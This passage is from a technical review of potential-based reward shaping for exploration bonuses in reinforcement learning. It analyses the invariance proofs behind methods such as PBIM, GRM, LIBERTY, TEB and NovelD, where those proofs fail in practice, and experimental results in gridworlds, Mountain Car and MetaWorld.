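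Using the same pull count directly as the bonus, without taking differences, produced an agent that never became optimal. It stuck with the first winning lever regardless of later payouts. If the first pull wins, that lever is the worse one one time in ten. The experiment compares the two forms cleanly, although the potential here discourages exploration.

### Preserving the policy in an ordinary task

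Most reinforcement learning looks for a good policy in one environment, and there the first theorem isn't enough. In an episode of $N$ steps that starts at training step $t$, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\gamma^N\phi(h_{t+N}) - \phi(h_t)$$

The agent can't change $\phi(h_t)$, but its actions during the episode affect $\phi(h_{t+N})$. PBIM's final deduction removes this influence. Lidayan and colleagues consider that inappropriate for a potential that measures information, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. They keep the final potential and restrict how it can change.

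Their second theorem requires that the potential is bounded and never decreases, so for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a point in training after which no episode raises it by $\varepsilon$ or more. From then on, an agent that maximises the shaped return comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible task return.

Suppose that every episode in the five-cell maze lasts ten steps, with the agent waiting after it reaches the goal, and that the agent has seen every cell except D. Entering D raises the count from 4 to 5, which adds $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ to the shaped return. The detour lowers the task return by only 0.15, so the policy with the highest shaped return takes it. The agent therefore has an incentive to explore, which PBIM never gives in the long run. By the next episode D is no longer new, so the incentive is gone and the direct route is best again.

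If the potential weren't bounded, the incentive might never disappear. A television with endlessly many different images would keep raising a count of distinct observations, so the agent would receive a reward for watching it in every episode.

A bounded potential that can fall causes a different problem. Suppose the potential is the current prediction error, which is 1 in front of a noisy television and 0 elsewhere. In every eight-step episode with $\gamma = 0.95$, finishing in front of the screen is worth 0.66 more than finishing anywhere else. The reward has the potential-based form, but the agent can collect the same increase repeatedly because the potential drops in between.

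The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Suppose the agent has seen all five cells, so that each step gives a shaping reward of $-0.5$, and an added action at S ends the episode at once with no task reward. Quitting yields $-0.5$. Walking to the goal yields 0.81 from the task and $-1.355$ from the shaping, a total of $-0.545$, so the agent quits. Lidayan and colleagues fix this by adding, on the last step, all the shaping that the unused steps would have given. In practice, they multiply the final potential by $\gamma^{N_{\max}-N}$, where $N_{\max}$ is the time limit and $N$ the actual length.

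Even then, the guarantee is narrower than the theorem's wording suggests. If the agent settles on the direct route without ever entering D, the count stays at 4, and the policy with the highest shaped return takes the detour no matter how long training continues. The proof relies on the potential growing along the agent's own history. It rules out only an agent that keeps running the detour policy, because running it uses up the reward for the detour. It doesn't estimate how long this takes.

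### Levers and Mountain Car

Lidayan and colleagues tested a potential equal to the number of distinct levers the agent had tried, in a task with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. They trained the agent with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and averaged the results over 32 runs. The agent tried more levers than it did with random exploration alone and still ended up pulling the right one every time. Once it has tried all 100, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaping reward is $-10$ per pull. The right lever then yields a total of 0 and every other lever yields $-10$, so the right one is still the best choice. An agent given a bonus for varied recent choices instead alternated between the right lever and others, which earned it more shaped reward but less task reward.

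Mountain Car is a somewhat harder test. A car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain the momentum it needs to reach a goal on the other. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The researchers trained PPO ten times with each of three rewards for distance from the bottom of the valley:

| What the agent receives | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance, as a direct bonus | Climbs farther early on, then learns to avoid the goal and collect more bonus |
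| Changes in current distance | Keeps the right optimum but doesn't learn faster |
| Changes in the greatest distance so far | Learns to reach the goal sooner |

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the second version doesn't help because the car must roll back after each climb, which lowers the potential. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far never falls. They smoothed this potential by moving it halfway towards each new record, because the car sometimes sets a record by luck before it can get that far reliably.

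The experiment shows that the choice of potential can decide whether shaping helps, even when both choices are safe. But climbing the slope is almost the whole task in Mountain Car, so distance up the slope is an obvious measure of progress. Designers have no such obvious measure in most games.

### Rebuilding a curiosity bonus

ICM's prediction error can fall as well as rise, so it can't serve directly as the potential. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials.

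One potential measures how unfamiliar the current state is, using the error of a prediction model that stays fixed throughout an episode. This is an ordinary potential over states, so the 1999 result applies. The other measures how accurate ICM's predictions have become on a fixed set of transitions. It uses the best accuracy so far, smoothed, so it never falls. Watching a noisy television can't improve this accuracy for long, because the next image is random. The designer can refresh the fixed model between episodes, but can refresh the set of transitions only after enough episodes for the accuracy to level off. Each refresh of the transitions restarts the wait for the second theorem's guarantee.

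The conversion was tested in a row of eight states, S0 to S7, with a reward only at S7. The agent could move left or right or watch television, which in S1 and S2 sent it at random to one of those two states. Episodes lasted eight steps. When the original curiosity bonus was strong enough, a Q-learning agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no task reward. With the converted bonus, the agent didn't get stuck, and over 20 runs it found S7 faster than an agent with no bonus. Each of the two potentials also helped on its own.

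The result is good evidence that the conversion removes the trap, but weaker evidence about exploration, because the researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand. The errors were 0 at S0, 1 at the next three states and 3 at the last four, so the potential rose towards the reward. The conversion also takes more design work than PBIM, which accepts a curiosity bonus unchanged.

### Learned distances as potentials

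Another group of methods measures novelty as distance from a reference state. In 2023, Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric*, introduced LIBERTY, which learns such a distance and uses it as a potential. It builds on the *bisimulation metric*, in which two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states:

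$$d(s_i,s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\,W(d)(P_i,P_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the expected reward in state $s_i$ under the current policy, and $P_i$ is the distribution of the next state. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

In the five-cell maze, under the optimal policy, J is at distance 1.71 from S and C is at 1.81. The dead end D is a different place from S but is at distance 0, because the metric measures only differences that matter for the task, and S and D both lead to J and neither gives a reward. With distance from S as the potential, stepping from J into D gives a bonus of $-1.71$, while stepping from J to C gives only $-0.08$.

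Wang and colleagues found that this distance alone can reward pointless changes. In *Super Mario Bros.*, randomly moving monsters keep changing the state whatever the player does. LIBERTY therefore adds a third term from a network that, like ICM's, infers the agent's action from consecutive observations. The potential is the resulting distance from the initial state, $\Phi(s) = d(s,s_0)$.

Wang and colleagues tested LIBERTY on six simulated robots that received their accumulated reward only every 10 or 40 steps. Averaged over ten runs per setting, it outscored the other bonus and shaping methods in 9 of 12 settings. On HalfCheetah with a delay of 40, LIBERTY scored 2,039, against 1,798 for the runner-up and 1,276 for RND. Without the action term, it scored 1,231. A delay of 40 steps is a mild form of sparse reward, and they acknowledge that LIBERTY may struggle on tasks that require long,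 hard exploration.

The bisimulation metric is weak for exploration because, until the agent finds some reward, $|r_i - r_j|$ is zero everywhere and the distances shrink to zero as well. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TEB, which replaces the actual rewards with random samples from a learned reward predictor. The predictor's remaining uncertainty keeps the distances positive. TEB's reference point is an average over the current training batch instead of the initial state.

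On MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks that the agent solves from images, they report these best success rates over three runs:

| Task | TEB | ICM | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-out-of-hole | 93.1% | 76.1% | 50.2% |
| Pick-place | 98.2% | 95.5% | 77.6% |
| Push-back | 98.4% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| Box-close | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Stick-pull | 87.8% | 71.5% | 62.7% |
| Coffee-push | 91.7% | 87.0% | 79.1% |

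RAP also learns its image representation from a bisimulation-type metric. Part of TEB's lead comes from its representation, since adding that representation to ICM improved ICM too. The bonus weight ranged from 0.05 on Stick-pull to 10 on Push-back.

A cleaner test of the bonus used two-dimensional mazes with no task reward and no representation learning. Across ten runs of 100,000 steps, TEB covered 87% of one square maze, compared with 71% for the best alternative, 54% for ICM and 42% for RND. In the maze with a bottleneck, it led by only 47% to 46%.

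### Do the proofs cover a metric in training?

Both papers base their claim of policy invariance on the 1999 result for a fixed potential $\Phi(s)$, but the networks that compute these distances change throughout training. Wang and colleagues prove that their metric converges if the policy keeps improving, but the proof covers repeated exact application of the metric's definition, not gradient descent on a neural network. If a network did stop changing, the 1999 result would apply from then on.

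Until the network settles, it matters when the program computes each potential. If the program always uses the latest weights, the network may update after the agent enters a state but before it leaves, which breaks Devlin and Kudenko's rule that the potentials computed at those two moments must match. Freezing the network during each episode and setting the final potential to zero would satisfy this rule, but neither invariance theorem includes these conditions.

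Liang and colleagues avoid this mismatch. Their algorithm stores past steps and recalculates both potentials with the same weights whenever it learns from a step. Each update therefore uses a single version of the metric, although the Q-estimates have to keep adjusting as the metric changes.

Their potential has a more serious problem, because its formula includes the action:

$$\Phi(s_t) = c_R\,|\hat r(s_t,a_t) - r_\star| + c_T\,W\big(\hat P(s_t,a_t),\,z_\star\big)$$

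Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the predicted reward and next state, $r_\star$ and $z_\star$ are the batch averages, and $c_R$ and $c_T$ are weights. The proof requires shaping to lower the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, but this formula lowers it most for actions with unusual predicted outcomes. In the long run, the shaping would then favour actions with ordinary outcomes, the opposite of what an exploration bonus is for. LIBERTY's definition also involves actions, but its network takes only the two states as input, so its learned potential doesn't depend on the action the agent is choosing.

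The tests without task reward show why the theorems can't explain the results. If the shaping rewards cancelled perfectly, every policy would earn the same return, and a fully trained agent would have no reason to explore. The high coverage must come from estimates that hadn't converged, from changes in the metric, or from potential left over at the end of an episode. These results are evidence that learned distances guide exploration well, but not that shaping preserves the optimal policies.

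### NovelD and the cost of clipping

NovelD also pays for a change in novelty but gives up the cancellation on purpose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD* (2021), wanted to reward an agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. Their bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F = \max\big[n(s') - \alpha\,n(s),\;0\big]$$

where $n$ is the RND error and $\alpha$ a constant. Without the maximum, and with $\alpha = 1/\gamma$, this would be GRM with a delay of one step applied to RND.

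The maximum sets every negative reward to zero, so the agent is not penalized for returning to familiar states. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022), which adapts NovelD to language descriptions of states, gives the same reason for using the maximum. But the sum telescopes only if the negative rewards are kept. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, one state has a novelty of 0.2 and its neighbour has a novelty of 1. The agent earns 0.8 for moving to the neighbour and 0 instead of $-0.8$ for moving back, so each round trip earns 0.8 until the novelty wears off. The agent on the simulated bicycle rode in circles for the same reason.

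Zhang and colleagues recognised that their agent could go back and forth to collect the bonus, so NovelD gives it only on the first visit to a state in each episode. This prevents loops but not detours. If D has a novelty of 1 in the five-cell maze and J has 0.1, entering D with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a bonus of 0.95, and no later step subtracts it. After discounting, the bonus is worth about 0.86, which exceeds the 0.15 of task return that the agent loses by taking the detour. NovelD relies on declining novelty to protect the task, and Zhang and colleagues expect novelty to reach zero after enough exploration.

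The exploration method NovelD solved all the static MiniGrid tasks in the study within 120 million steps, while the other methods got no reward on half of them. In a fixed maze of seven rooms, NovelD explored every room within 4.6 million steps, while RND was still stuck in the fifth room after 9.8 million.

One of the experiments removed the clipping. An agent with no task reward chose between four corridors of different lengths. RND visited two of them about 200 times each and another about 70,000 times, whereas unclipped NovelD visited each between 23,000 and 31,000 times. A difference of novelties can therefore spread exploration widely even when it includes penalties. In MiniGrid, though, Zhang and colleagues varied both $\alpha$ and the lowest reward the agent could receive, and found that $\alpha = 0.5$ with a minimum of zero worked best. At that setting, before clipping, the reward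 is half an ordinary novelty bonus and half a difference of novelties:

$$n(s') - \tfrac12 n(s) = \tfrac12 n(s') + \tfrac12\big[n(s') - n(s)\big]$$

The best-performing version thus kept a large part of the bonus that a potential-based method would have cancelled.

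## What does the guarantee cover, and where does it stop?

Forbes and colleagues state the guarantee behind PBIM and GRM for the set of optimal policies, but the zero total also preserves the ranking of all other policies. The guarantee doesn't ensure that a learning algorithm will find a good policy, and several common features of training programs can break the cancellation the proof relies on.

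### Every policy keeps its return

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected task return of a policy $\pi$ from the start of an episode, and $J'(\pi)$ its expected return with the converted bonus included. The converted rewards $F'_t$ sum to zero in every possible episode, so they also average to zero over whichever episodes $\pi$ produces:

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^tF'_t\Big] = J(\pi)$$

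After the conversion, a policy that beat another by 0.15 still beats it by 0.15, however bad both are. This is useful because many agents can't carry out the optimal policy. For example, an agent with no memory that can't tell two corridors apart has to behave the same way in both. The best policy available to that agent is still its best after the conversion.

Fixed potentials also preserve the ranking of all policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result for fixed potentials to algorithms that keep some randomness in their choices by using a "soft" Q-function, which includes a bonus for randomness. Shaping lowers the soft Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the action probabilities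 stay the same.

The identity for $J$ holds even if the bonus is not future-agnostic, because that assumption matters only for choices partway through an episode. It also holds when actions in one episode affect the bonuses in later ones, because the bonuses in those episodes also sum to zero.

### When is a potential necessary?

Ng and colleagues' converse result shows that other kinds of bonus can do harm, not that they always do. *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem: if a shaping reward $F(s,a,s')$ does not have the potential-based form, then *there exist* rules for the environment and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal for the original one. That environment need not be the one the designer cares about.

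Suppose we add a reward of 0.01 to the five-cell maze for each step from J into the dead end. No potential can produce this reward, since the agent could go in and out of D and collect it every time. But each round trip also delays the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a goal worth $R$, the trip pays only if

$$0.01 + 0.81 \times 0.9R > 0.9R$$

or $R < 0.058$. The goal is worth 1, so the added reward is harmless here. In a maze with the same layout and a goal worth 0.05, the agent would do best to go in and out of the dead end forever. A designer who doesn't know the size of the task reward can't rule this out, and the theorem is about designers in that position. It also concerns only fixed functions of $s$, $a$ and $s'$, which excludes most exploration bonuses from the start.

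Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that any non-trivial environment allows safe rewards that don't meet the boundary condition. A bonus preserves the set of optimal policies if the optimal actions stay tied and every other action stays worse. At J, going east beats going south by 0.171, so a bonus could add anything less than that to the return for going south without changing the optimal policies. PBIM and GRM keep the full 0.171 margin, which is more than is needed to preserve the optimal policies.

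### An earlier conversion that failed

The conversion that Harutyunyan, Devlin, Vrancx and Nowé proposed in 2015 came with a proof of policy invariance, and the proof was wrong. Their method starts with a reward for following advice, which can be any bounded function $A(s,a)$. While the agent trains, the program learns a second value function $\Phi(s,a)$ from the negative of the advice, and it adds

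$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s',a') - \Phi_t(s,a)$$

to the task reward. Once $\Phi$ has settled, it equals $-A$ plus the discounted $\Phi$ of the next step, on average. The added reward then averages $A$, so the method reproduces the advice as a difference of potentials, much as $-U_t$ reproduces an exploration bonus.

According to the original proof, this shaping lowers the Q-values by the *initial* potential $\Phi_0(s,a)$, which is harmless if the program sets it to zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, recalculated the sum and got the *current* potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$ instead. The two agree only for the first action of an episode. After that, the correction differs between actions and can change which one looks best. Once $\Phi$ has settled, the agent optimises the task reward plus the raw advice, with no guarantee that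 the optimal policy stays the same.

They demonstrated the failure in a four-cell grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. The advice was deliberately bad and gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents with the converted advice didn't converge to the shortest route. Starting with 30% or 50% random actions instead of 10% didn't help. Agents that added $\Phi_t$ back to their Q-values before choosing an action found the optimal policy.

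However, when the advice was good, the repaired method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice makes $\Phi$ fall during training. The repair adds the latest, lowest value of $\Phi$, while the rewards already received reflect earlier, higher values. The difference counts against the advised action. They then proposed PIES, which fades the advice out.

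PBIM doesn't have the same flaw, because the action that the agent is choosing can't affect the outstanding balance $B_t$.

### Does the result hold in the original environment?

Forbes and colleagues allow the potential to depend on every state and action throughout training, and say the optimal policies of the underlying environment still don't change. Bahrpeyma warned against claims of this kind in August 2026. A standard invariance proof applies to a decision problem whose state includes everything the potential depends on. If the potential depends on the weights of a neural network, the proof applies to a larger problem that includes those weights, and invariance in that problem doesn't imply invariance in the original.

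He distinguishes five cases. The examples in the last column follow from how each method computes its potential.

| What the potential depends on | Where invariance holds, according to Bahrpeyma | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | In the original problem with time added to the state | A state potential whose weight fades on a fixed schedule |
| A summary that is enough to predict its own next value, such as visit counts | In the problem with the summary added | PBIM or GRM with a count bonus; a BAMPF that counts distinct states |
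| The learner's internal quantities, such as network weights or the current policy | In a problem that includes the learner; for the original problem it "should not be claimed" | PBIM or GRM with RND or ICM; a BAMPF based on ICM's accuracy |
| The full history, with no adequate summary | In a problem defined over histories | BAMPFs in general |
| Information that arrived only after the step | The proof doesn't apply | A deduction recomputed later while the bonus keeps its old value |

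Only the first two cases typically give a result one can check in the original environment, and the second requires the summary to be adequate. Bahrpeyma isn't entirely consistent about this. When he summarizes the theorems, he lists PBIM and GRM as preserving the optimal policies of the original episodic problem, without excepting bonuses that come from a neural network.

On this question, Forbes and colleagues are right about PBIM and GRM, because the converted bonuses total zero over each episode. Take a policy that looks only at the current cell, and pair it with an RND network in any condition. The network's weights determine both the bonuses and the deduction that cancels them, so the policy's expected return is still $J(\pi)$. The ranking of ordinary policies in the original environment therefore doesn't change, even though the converted reward is not a function of the original state.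 Bahrpeyma is right that this doesn't follow from Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials. It follows from the zero total, which holds whatever the bonus depends on.

The same reply doesn't work for BAMPFs, because their rewards don't sum to zero within an episode. For ordinary tasks, Lidayan and colleagues therefore claim only that behavior eventually becomes near-optimal.

The second part of the warning still applies even though the converted bonus totals zero. Standard convergence results for reinforcement learning require a reward that depends on the state in a fixed way, and a converted bonus doesn't do so in the original state space. An algorithm can therefore fail to find the best policy even though the conversion preserves the ranking of policies.

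### What the critic doesn't know

The invariance theorem of Forbes and colleagues is about which policy is best. It doesn't show that a given algorithm will reach that policy, how long that will take, or how much the agent will chase bonuses on the way. So it doesn't ensure, as they say it does, that an agent will eventually unlearn the false associations that PBIM can teach it.

This example shows how an agent can get stuck permanently. An agent chooses between two doors into the same room, then takes one final step that ends the episode. The left door has a task reward of −0.1 and a bonus of 1, and the right door has neither. If the agent came through the left door, PBIM deducts $1/\gamma$ on the final step. Over the whole episode, the left door is worth −0.1 and the right door is worth 0, the same as without the bonus.

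Suppose the agent learns by Q-learning, with a table that has a single entry, of value $v$, for the room. The left door appears to be worth $0.9 + \gamma v$ and the right door $\gamma v$. As the agent experiences deductions, $v$ falls, which lowers the estimated values of both doors equally. The agent keeps choosing left, just as it would with the original bonus, because the table can't record that the deduction depends on which door the agent used.

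An algorithm that compares the returns of whole episodes would choose correctly. In between are the algorithms that assign credit with the setting $\lambda$. If the deduction comes $D$ steps after the choice and the critic can't distinguish the two histories in the meantime, the apparent advantage of the left door is

$$-0.1 + (1-\lambda^D)$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ this is −0.05 for a delay of one step, so the agent chooses right, and +0.30 for a delay of ten steps, so it chooses left. The second term is the same share of the bonus that guides exploration early in training. Normally this guidance fades as the critic learns about the deductions, but here it can't, however long the agent trains.

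Adding the outstanding balance to the critic's input would solve the problem. For PBIM, this means one extra number. GRM with a delay of $D$ also needs the due time of each pending deduction if the critic is to predict individual rewards. A network with memory might learn to track the balance without being given it. Forbes and colleagues used such a network in DoorKey, because the agent could see only part of the grid, but their cliff-walking agents used ordinary Q-tables. However, a critic that receives the balance as an input may learn to cancel the bonus before the bonus has encouraged exploration.

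### Episodes that run out of time

PBIM has to make its deduction when an episode reaches its time limit, just as it does when the agent reaches the goal. Forbes and colleagues set this limit at 640 steps in DoorKey and at 50 and 100 steps in their two versions of cliff walking. If the program skips the deduction at the limit, an agent can keep its whole bonus by letting time run out. A steady bonus of 0.1 per step over 100 steps has a discounted value of 6.3 at $\gamma = 0.99$, far more than a goal reward of 1.

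When an episode reaches its time limit, many training programs add the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed, so that the agent doesn't learn that a good state is worthless. After a PBIM deduction, this term acts as a nonzero final potential, which is the problem Grześ identified. A trained critic's estimate for the bonus part is minus the average balance in that state, so the agent does better if time runs out in a state where agents usually arrive with a small balance. A program can avoid this by using a separate critic for the bonus and treating the time limit as a real ending for the bonus only.

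In tasks without episodes, PBIM would never make its deduction, because there is no last step. GRM with a fixed delay of $D$ steps avoids this problem in principle, although its published proof assumes that episodes end. After $T$ steps, GRM has deducted all but the last $D$ bonuses. If the bonuses are bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the discounted value of those remaining bonuses shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

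### Two discount factors

The proofs use a single discount factor, but agents with separate critics often use two. Burda and colleagues' RND agent, for instance, discounted the task reward by 0.999 per step and the bonus by 0.99. The guarantee still holds if the conversion uses the bonus's discount factor, because the converted bonus then sums to zero in its own stream, regardless of the task reward.

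If the program uses the wrong factor, part of each bonus survives. Let $\gamma_c$ be the factor in the conversion and $\gamma_b$ the one with which the agent adds up its bonuses. For a bonus $F$ that GRM deducts $D$ steps later, the part left over is

$$F\,\Big(1 - (\gamma_b/\gamma_c)^D\Big)$$

| Delay | Conversion at 0.999, learning at 0.99 | Conversion at 0.99, learning at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
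| $D = 10$ | +8.7% of $F$ | −9.5% |
| $D = 100$ | +60% | −147% |

In the first column, the agent keeps a long-run incentive to seek the bonus, while in the second it has one to avoid anything new.

### Stored experience

Q-learning with neural networks usually stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. By the time the agent trains on a step, the step's bonus may have changed. Suppose a state earned a bonus of 1 on the first visit, and the program stored a deduction of $1/\gamma$ on the following step. If the RND error for that state has since fallen to 0.2, and the program recomputes the bonus but keeps the old deduction, the pair is now worth $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$ after discounting. The agent then learns to avoid the state because it used to be novel.

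Bahrpeyma distinguishes this mistake from two safer options. The program can store every reward as the agent received it, which keeps the original cancellation. Or it can recompute both halves from the current network, so that the rewards change but still cancel. For a potential over states, the second option is ordinary shaping with the current potential. Liang and colleagues' algorithm does this with its learned distances. Recomputing is more awkward for PBIM, because a final deduction depends on every earlier observation in the episode.

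Neither option gives the learner a stable target. With stored rewards, a training batch mixes steps from many stages of training, so its bonuses and deductions may come from different episodes and needn't balance. With recomputed rewards, the target changes whenever the network does. Bahrpeyma suggests freezing the potential for a while and emptying the buffer before each update, which discards data, but he found no controlled study that compares these options. PPO and similar algorithms discard their data after each round of training, so they avoid the storage problem, though their bonuses still change from round to round.

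### Approximation and scaling

The theorem also assumes exact Q-values. In a PBIM episode, the balance lowers the Q-value of every action by the same amount, so in theory its size doesn't matter. But a neural network has to estimate these Q-values, and its errors may differ between actions. At J, the choice depends on a difference of 0.171. If the balance is 50, an error of half a percent in one estimate can reverse the ranking. The amounts can get much larger. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus from the first step of a 640-step episode leads to a final deduction more than 600 times its size.

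Rescaling rewards can stop the bonuses and deductions from cancelling. Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their typical size. If that estimate is 2 when the agent gets a bonus and 1 when the deduction arrives, the agent gains half the bonus but loses the full amount. The program should therefore rescale the bonus before converting it. Clipping the converted rewards to a fixed range has a similar effect, because it shrinks a large final deduction but leaves the small bonuses before it unchanged.

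Even changes that make no difference in theory can affect learning. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential measurably changes how well shaping works with neural networks. Adding $c$ to every potential except the final one, which has to stay at zero, changes an episode's exact return by $-c$, however long the episode lasts. Bahrpeyma argues that keeping the final potential fixed while the others move alters the incentive to finish, but this isn't true for exact returns. TheSHIFT changes only the timing of the rewards. With a positive $c$, the agent loses $(1-\gamma)c$ on each ordinary step and $c$ on the last one, and a learner that hasn't yet worked out the total may respond to either.

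## Does the rewriting stop bonus-chasing in small test environments?

Converting a bonus doesn't change which policy is best, but an agent in training may still chase the bonus for millions of steps. In their May 2024 paper, Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in three gridworlds small enough that good behaviour is easy to recognise: a locked-door puzzle called DoorKey, and a short and a long version of cliff walking. In their October 2024 paper, they added GRM and ran the cliff experiments again. In DoorKey, most of the conversions did better than the plain bonus wherever the plain bonus caused trouble. The two papers disagree about cliff walking, so those results are harder to use.

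### The DoorKey experiment

The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to the goal in the bottom-right corner of an 8 by 8 grid. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. Each episode has a new layout and a limit of 640 steps. The agent sees at most a 7 by 7 square in front of it, so its network has a memory. Forbes and colleagues trained it with PPO for 10 million steps.

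The bonus was $\alpha/n(s)$, the within-episode count bonus from the procrastination example. For the count, a state is the agent's position and whether it holds the key. Direction is ignored, so turning on the spot counts as another visit to the same state. The program reads position and key from the environment's internal data because Forbes and colleagues wanted a bonus that depends on more than the agent's observations.

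The experiments compared eight reward schemes: no bonus, the plain bonus, and normalised and unnormalised versions of PBIM, GRM with $D = 10$ and GRM with $D = 1$. Each scheme ran at three settings of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, chosen so that the bonus would change the best action rarely, sometimes or often.

The best policy reaches the goal as soon as possible, so episode length measures how good a policy is. A run counts as converged if no episode in its last 1,000 log records ran out of time. Its time to convergence is when the average episode length first drops below the run's final average. Each table cell gives the number of steps to convergence, in millions, then the average number of steps per episode at the end of the run.

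| Reward scheme | Mildest setting ($\alpha = 0.005$, $\gamma = 0.99$) | Middle setting ($\alpha = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.995$) | Harshest setting ($\alpha = 0.025$, $\gamma = 0.995$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 / 35.9 | never / 634.8 | never / 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 / 37.3 | 2.88 / 60.5 | 6.07 / 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 / 36.4 | 1.67 / 51.8 | 1.26 / 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 2.29 / 37.1 | never / 635.9 | never / 634.7 |
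| GRM $D = 10$, normalised | 1.85 / 36.8 | 1.50 / 37.1 | 1.19 / 38.0 |
| GRM $D = 10$, not normalised | 1.01 / 37.4 | 1.17 / 37.6 | 1.18 / 37.6 |
| GRM $D = 1$, normalised | 8.71 / 36.9 | 2.62 / 36.3 | 1.67 / 37.5 |
| GRM $D = 1$, not normalised | 5.39 / 36.2 | never / 634.5 | 5.86 / 35.7 |

In the harshest setting, on the right, the agent with the plain bonus took 6.07 million steps to converge and still needed 62.0 steps per episode, though it finished the task every time. With unnormalised GRM and a delay of ten steps, the agent converged after 1.18 million steps and needed 37.6. The extra 24 steps reduce the value of reaching the goal only modestly. At $\gamma = 0.995$, a goal reached in 38 steps is worth about 0.83 at the start of the episode, and a goal reached in 62 steps is worth about 0.74.

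The mildest setting, on the left, is a control, because there was hardly any bonus-chasing to stop. A first visit to a tile adds 0.005 to the reward, while one step of delay lowers it by 0.007 or more in an episode of ordinary length. The plain bonus converged after 1.46 million steps and normalised PBIM after 1.67 million, and the plain bonus's final episodes were less than one step longer. Both were faster than no bonus. A designer who had already found a harmless scale for the bonus would have gained almost nothing from PBIM.

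The convergence times need careful reading because each run has to reach its own final average, so a run that ends with a poor policy has an easier target. In the harshest setting, normalised PBIM took 1.26 million steps to get down to 51 steps per episode, not to 38. A run can also look slow if it learns a decent policy early and then improves very gradually, which may explain part of the 6.07 million steps for the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues concede that this happened in the mildest setting, where the agent with normalised GRM and $D = 10$ learned to reach the goal consistently before the plain-bonus agent did but took slightly longer to bring its average down, so it ranks lower in the table. They had chosen the measure before running the experiments and kept it.

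### How much of the delay was bonus-chasing?

The trained agent's 62 steps are probably not the optimum for the combined reward. In the harshest setting, a first visit to a tile adds 0.025 to the reward, and each step of delay reduces the reward the agent can still expect by only about 0.5%. An agent that maximised the combined reward would tour most of the tiles, many of them more than once, and would probably take longer than 62 steps. The trained agent seems to have learned a policy somewhere between the best one for the task and the best one for the combined reward.

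Normalised PBIM gives another reason for caution, because it also ended with long episodes, at 51.2 steps, while other schemes got down to about 36. Policy invariance kept the shortest route optimal, and the agent had almost nine million more training steps to find it after it "converged", so the extra 15 steps must come from the learning process. Some of the plain bonus's extra steps may come from there too. The amount of bonus each agent collected late in training would help separate this cause from bonus-chasing, but Forbes and colleagues report only episode lengths and convergence times.

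In May they attributed the longer episodes at $\gamma = 0.995$ to the higher discount factor, which they thought made the environment harder to learn. Their later results count against this, because every GRM agent that converged at the same discount factor ended between 35.7 and 38.0 steps. In October they suggested instead that PBIM can fool the agent too thoroughly, so that it doesn't quite reach the optimal policy in reasonable time. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a bonus steers the agent more strongly when it is deducted later.

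### What normalisation and delay changed

Without normalisation, PBIM failed completely in both settings with $\gamma = 0.995$. Its episodes averaged about 635 steps, the same as for the agent with no bonus, so nearly all of them ran out of time. A rough example shows what may have gone wrong. Suppose an untrained agent stumbles on the goal after 200 steps, having gone round 40 states five times. PBIM then deducts about 4.6 in the harshest setting and about 2.0 in the mildest, against a goal reward of 1. The first success looks like a loss in both cases, but the loss is much larger in the setting where the agent never learned the task.

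For a delay of one step, the effect of normalisation depended on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.995$ the normalised version was clearly better, and the unnormalised one failed once and converged late once. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the unnormalised version was better, and the normalised one needed 8.71 million steps, almost three times as many as an agent with no bonus. Forbes and colleagues' explanation, based on the small steady reward for staying put, has the weaknesses described earlier.

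They describe $D = 1$ as slower than PBIM but closer to the optimal policy. This is right for the normalised versions at $\gamma = 0.995$. It is wrong for the unnormalised versions in the harshest setting, where $D = 1$ converged and PBIM didn't. In the mildest setting, normalised PBIM ended with slightly shorter episodes than normalised $D = 1$.

A delay of ten steps was the only choice that worked in every case. All six runs converged within 1.85 million steps and ended between 36.8 and 38.0, and normalisation made little difference. Forbes and colleagues call this delay a "sweet spot" between the two extremes, but it was the only one they tried between 1 and the end of the episode, in an environment where a good episode lasts about 36 steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the right delay is ten steps, a quarter of an episode or anything from five to thirty.

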